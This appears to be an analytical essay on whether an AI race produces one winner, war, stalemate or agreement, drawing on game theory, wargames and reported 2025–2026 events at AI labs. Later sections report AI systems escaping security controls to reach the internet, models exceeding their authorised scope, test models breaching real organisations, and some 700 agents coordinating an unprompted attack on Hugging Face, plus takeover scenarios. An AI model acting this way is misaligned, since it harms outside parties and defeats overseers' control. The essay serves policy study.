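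Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fought today, the weaker one would win 40% of the time and each side would suffer damage worth 15, so the weaker state can expect 25 from war and the stronger one 45. A peaceful division of 30 and 70 is better for both. But once the stronger state has superintelligence, the weaker one would win only 5% of wars. The damage it suffered would then exceed what it could expect to win, and the stronger state could take back nearly all of the 30. The weaker state knows this, so it prefers to fight now for an expected 25. It may fight even if both governments are honest and neither wants a war.

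In Intelligence Rising, runners-up attacked for this reason in quite a few games, and the facilitators came to think that a guarantee of the loser's autonomy was critical. The guarantee has to be one the leader can't take back. For instance, the leader could share its model weights and enough compute to run them, but it would then no longer be dominant. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let states make binding commitments. That could solve the problem, but only if the AI existed before the runner-up had to decide whether to attack.

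In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead forces the leader to neglect safety, while a large one lets it be careful. But a large lead also makes the runner-up consider an attack. The only change that reduces both dangers is to make defeat less frightening for the runner-up.

Uncertainty can also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same race and each conclude that it would win a war. One may not know that the other has already broken into its computer networks. A government that wrongly fears a first strike could also be quick to fire in a crisis.

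Fearon himself doubts that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. He argues, as cited by Rendall and colleagues, that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the shift in power would be smaller than the runner-up fears, and the commitment problem would be smaller too. But the runner-up would have to believe this to be reassured, and it cannot test the claim before the superintelligence exists.

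### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could prevent a single winner. They expect major powers to disable a rival's AI project before it finishes if it might leave them far behind. The rival could dominate them if the project succeeded, and would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. Once all sides understand that such projects would be attacked, they have little reason to try to pull ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

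The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is very likely to work. Suppose a successful project is worth 1 to the state that starts it and a ruined one is worth −0.2. Starting is worthwhile unless the chance of ruin is above 83%. If rivals detect 80% of projects in time and can disable 80% of those they detect, the chance of ruin is only 64%. The state would go ahead, and it would succeed 36% of the time.

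*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. Satellites can reveal a large data centre but not what runs inside it. With strong research feedback, the capability gap looks harmless until the last few months, so a rival that waits for clear evidence may have no time left to act.

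Sabotage also has to keep working. If each attempt delays a project by six months and succeeds 80% of the time, a rival that wants to delay the project by five years needs ten successes in a row, which it would achieve only 11% of the time.

Escalation is the other weakness. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a ladder that runs from cyberattacks and tampering with models up to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. A threat to hack a data centre is credible, but the project may recover from an attack within weeks. A missile strike would do more lasting damage, but against a nuclear power it might start a war worse than losing the race. If the leader protects itself well against hacking, its rivals must either accept its lead or make a threat they might not dare to carry out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider escalation the typical result of an American crash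 project to build superintelligence, and the death of all humanity the worst foreseeable result.

Sabotage could even help produce a single winner if only one side can use it, because a leader that can disable other projects while protecting its own could keep its lead for as long as it wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state that races to AGI as one that avoids slowing its own AI development and tries to slow its competitors'.

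### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that if both are true, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it.

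Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The adversaries might not understand how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or the adversaries might think they can win the race themselves.

The last possibility makes war less likely because the race is close, but Armstrong and colleagues predict the least safety in close races. It might also be the most realistic of the three, since the runner-up can keep believing that it will win long after this has stopped being true.

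A state that avoids war must still keep control of its AI. A decisive advantage would require a very rapid rise in capability, which also makes losing control more likely. Even a controllable superintelligence could destroy American democracy, because whoever directed it would have as much power over other Americans as the country had over other states. If the United States had a 70% chance of overcoming each of the three dangers (war, loss of control and the end of its democracy), and they were independent, it would have only a 34% chance of overcoming all of them.

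This argument is convincing against someone who holds both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to improve gradually and wants a general technological lead, but Katzke and Futerman accept that position and do not count it as racing. A committed racer could reply that a 34% chance of success is better than letting China try. That reply works only if China would race anyway, so it depends on whether China can be trusted not to.

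Katzke and Futerman think states could build this trust through verification, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. That seems doubtful if the companies that sell AI to the public are also trying to build superintelligence with the same staff and data centres.

### Which incentives lead to which ending

| Incentives | Ending they favour |
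| --- | --- |
| The runner-up can live with losing, or learns about the lead too late to respond | One winner |
| The runner-up expects to lose its independence, sees it coming and thinks a limited attack would work | War |
| Each side can find and disable the other's project without starting a war | Stalemate |
| Both sides fear the AI itself, and each would quickly notice if the other cheated | Agreement |
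| Neither side fears the AI much, and the race is close | An unsafe AI, possibly followed by AI takeover |

One side can also win peacefully because the other gives way. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0 because the winner would treat the loser fairly well. Racing against a determined rival is then worth 0.3 and letting it win is worth 0.45, so giving way is better. Each side wants to race only if the other does not, so the stable results are the two in which one side races and the other lets it win. Reassuring the runner-up therefore makes war and disaster less likely but a single winner more likely.

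The runner-up's willingness to lose also affects which of the first two endings follows when a lead becomes visible. If the runner-up is unwilling, the leader needs to keep its lead secret until an attack can no longer stop it. New data centres on the scale of a national project would be hard to hide, but a better training method run on known data centres would be much easier to hide and would not be detected under a treaty that only counted chips.

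## Evidence from the actual AI race in 2025 and 2026

The AI 2027 exercise starts with one dominant American company, but no company led for long in 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the top model changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model held first place for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, at just over three months. Some of these changes may only be a company replacing its own best model.

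### How far apart the competitors are

Ratings by ordinary users also show a close race. In the Arena ranking, people vote on which model gave the better answer, and each model gets a rating like a chess player's. In March 2026, Anthropic was rated 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, while the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were rated 1,449 and 1,424 (Stanford HAI, 2026). By the usual chess formula, Anthropic's model would win 53% of votes against OpenAI's and 61% against DeepSeek's. But these votes are weak evidence about who would win a race, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can't tell which model would be better at designing its successor.

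The gap between countries is larger. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models.

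The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. In Intelligence Rising, cyber power often decided the game late in play, so a lag in hacking may matter more than the average lag.

A seven-month lead means being 1.5 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every month. Current figures suggest that a country could pull away more easily than a company, because a single American company would first have to stop its domestic rivals from overtaking it every few weeks.

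### Models that outsiders cannot see

Public rankings leave out models that developers haven't released. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, he thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three newer Anthropic models that finished training between July and October and were still unreleased in early November.

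Secret models distort the measured lead only when companies wait for different lengths of time before releasing them. Suppose two companies finish equally good models on the same day. If one releases its model immediately and the other waits four months, the ranking shows a four-month lead that doesn't exist. With equal waits, the ranking shows the right gap, only later. Even a two-month difference in waiting time would be longer than the typical stay at the top of Epoch's index.

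This also makes the gap between the United States and China uncertain. If American companies are holding back their best models, an open-weight developer that publishes its own quickly will look closer to the front than it is. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The upper end of his range is higher than Epoch's average, perhaps because he knows about models that Epoch cannot test.

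Two companies with equally good models may also differ in how much compute they can spend running them. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, points out that AI companies use their models internally with far more compute than any customer has. The company with more chips could then do more research, an advantage that model rankings would not show.

### Research feedback inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about research feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true speedup were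 closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Unreleased models also matter here, because someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

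According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR attributes most of Anthropic's current speedup, perhaps about 80%, to AI. If Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled, it would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR's estimate of the speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the gap may exist because its figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

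Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than benchmark scores suggest. In informal polls, employees with the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The poll answers and the benchmark scores could both be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. For example, if AI makes some tasks 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes twice as fast when the unchanged tasks originally took about 45% of the time. Even if AI did the other tasks instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast as before.

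The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives some evidence of such slow steps, describing how human code review became the constraint once Claude wrote most of the code. But companies can speed up review too, and METR saw no clear sign that algorithms, compute or data would stop further acceleration within 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more. The staff may also be overestimating how productive they are.

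Earlier estimates were mostly lower. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In a September paper, Cunningham and others judged that each improvement in AI would not yet produce enough further research to keep progress accelerating. METR's result doesn't settle this question, because a single doubling of the pace doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, which is what would make a small lead overwhelming.

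Anthropic also measures the share of its research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reported in September that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak support for that forecast, especially since Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. METR's interviewees also said that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone.

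Mowshowitz thinks the measured speedup is several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. If he is right, the exercise's fixed schedule may exaggerate the pace of the early stages less than its critics think. The speedup is weaker evidence about the pace of the later stages, up to superintelligence.

Research feedback helps one developer win only if its rivals speed up less. Suppose two companies start level, and AI doubles the first one's pace of progress and multiplies the second's by 1.5. After a year, the first has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the second a year and a half's worth, so the second needs another four months to reach the same point. Differences of this size could easily exist, but METR examined only Anthropic. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry.

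### Pauses with the race still open

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Players of Intelligence Rising have similarly refused to stop while others were racing.

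Several companies still slowed down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that slowing down was a competitive disadvantage. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

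On 12 September, Amodei published a plan to slow down AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Players in Intelligence Rising rarely made rigorous audits a priority, so the companies are doing better than the players on this point.

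Anthropic went further on 30 November and delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had forced the decision. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who have already moved. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the delay.

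Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest American rival, giving up six weeks would erase almost half its lead. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, it would erase between an eighth and a quarter.

The company also promised to wait 14 days before it uses any new model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The wait matters more when new models arrive often. If a company finishes one every six weeks, its capability researchers have to work with the previous model a third of the time, compared with less than a tenth of the time if it finishes one every six months.

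Outsiders can't easily verify any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. However, the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The disclosure makes it likely that the delay is real but doesn't show whether it is long enough.

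Investors did not treat caution as a serious disadvantage either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Part of that rise came from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety practices also help a company recruit. He says candidates who join Anthropic because of a practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. In Intelligence Rising, teams could gain soft power by championing safety, but a rule that sent researchers to the more careful team would make caution much less of a disadvantage.

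Even so, these pauses are weak evidence of how a company would behave with dominance within reach. Pausing for six weeks while the race is still open is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a finished system that could decide it, which no team in the 43 games did. Anthropic's capabilities were also improving at about twice their old pace during the weeks when Amodei called for a slowdown, an overlap noted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company can sincerely call for a slowdown and still move faster than before, because its existing AI is speeding up its research.

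### How much of a lead to spend on safety

Amodei rules out stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of China, much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, doubts that the United States would use its lead to improve safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that a larger lead was always better. A longer lead will not make a leader more cautious if it keeps raising the lead it considers safe.

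A slowdown may also reduce the American lead less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. If American companies held their models back for another six months before release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay about the same.

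Limits on compute would shrink the lead more, but by less than the size of the cut suggests. If each year of progress normally requires quadrupling compute, a company that gives up half its compute falls back only six months. That would erase most of a seven-month lead if China kept its pace, but China would also have less American progress to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. This supports Kokotajlo's argument for American regulation without waiting for China, although the estimate of what China could do alone is speculative.

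Governments have agreed to much less than the companies' leaders have proposed. In September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but not the pace of progress. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement requires anyone to give up a lead, so neither shows whether rivals would comply with a treaty that did. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both rejected the call for a slowdown. So far the race looks more like the early turns of Intelligence Rising, in which companies outpaced governments, than a game in which states control the race.

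### Secrecy and late disclosure

Companies can hide how fast they are progressing as well as their models. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

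METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a safety argument for secrecy, but keeping rivals from copying the methods may also help the leader pull further ahead.

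Disclosure of accidents has also been slow. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, a delay of up to about three months. In Intelligence Rising, a secret advance can stay hidden for a two-year turn, which seems long by comparison. But the real examples include only secrets that companies later revealed, so they leave out any project that is still secret.

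Secrecy matters more for a runner-up if progress is accelerating. A rival that discovers the leader's true position three months late has missed three months of progress at the old pace, but six months' worth if the pace has doubled. The embedded evaluators might reduce this problem among American companies if they could report what they see. They would help the Chinese government only if it could also read and trust their reports.

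### Copying and theft

ChinaTalk's estimate implies that following American companies roughly halves China's lag. Chinese companies can get much of this benefit without theft. They can train their models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation, adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, buy similar training material and read published research. Spies could also steal secrets or the model weights themselves, but outsiders cannot count successful thefts because victims may not notice them and have reasons to keep quiet if they do.

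The leading companies treat theft as a real danger. Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Better security should make leads last longer, which would help the country in front. It would also make the race very different from most games of Intelligence Rising, where theft was common.

Copying may keep a rival close to the leader without putting it ahead. No Chinese model has led Epoch's index since 2023, despite this copying. A rival that depends on the leader's released models also becomes weaker if the leader stops releasing them. Copying released models therefore offers less protection against a sudden, secret advance than stealing the newest weights would.

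### AI systems acting together

A critic of the AI 2027 exercises doubted that copies of an AI with separate tasks would act together. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Amodei writes that the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

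This is evidence that copies of an AI can coordinate without anyone asking them to, though many may not, since about 500 didn't take part. All the agents came from one company and were in the same test, so the case can't show whether AIs from rival companies would make the kind of bargain the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario describes.

The attack did little economic damage and gave the agents no lasting control. Amodei worries that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months by infecting huge numbers of computers. That would still be a first step towards dominating governments, which have armies and can disconnect machines. Wargame facilitators still have to imagine the later steps.

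### The games' assumptions compared with events

| Assumption in the games | What the evidence shows | Does it support a single winner? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company starts well ahead | The top model changes about every seven weeks; Chinese models trail by about seven months | No for a company, somewhat for the United States |
| AI speeds up the leader's research | Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, with wide uncertainty; comparable figures for its rivals are missing | Yes, if rivals speed up less |
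| Teams can hide their progress | Companies use unreleased models for months and withhold evidence of their pace | Yes, especially if progress accelerates |
| Rivals copy or steal research | Following American work roughly halves China's lag; the number of thefts is unknown | No, copying keeps rivals closer |
| Companies race and leave safety until the end | Companies have accepted pauses of weeks, but their AI is still improving quickly | Unclear |
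| Agreements to slow down are rare and usually fail | The White House accord is voluntary, and the US–China channel only covers incidents | Unclear, since no treaty has yet required a state to give up its lead |
| Copies of an AI act together | About 700 of 1,200 agents joined one attack | Somewhat, for an AI takeover |
| A developer close to dominance does not stop | Nobody can observe this yet | Unknown |
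| A runner-up attacks before it loses | Nobody can observe this yet | Unknown |
| A lead in AI can become lasting control | Nobody can observe this yet | Unknown |
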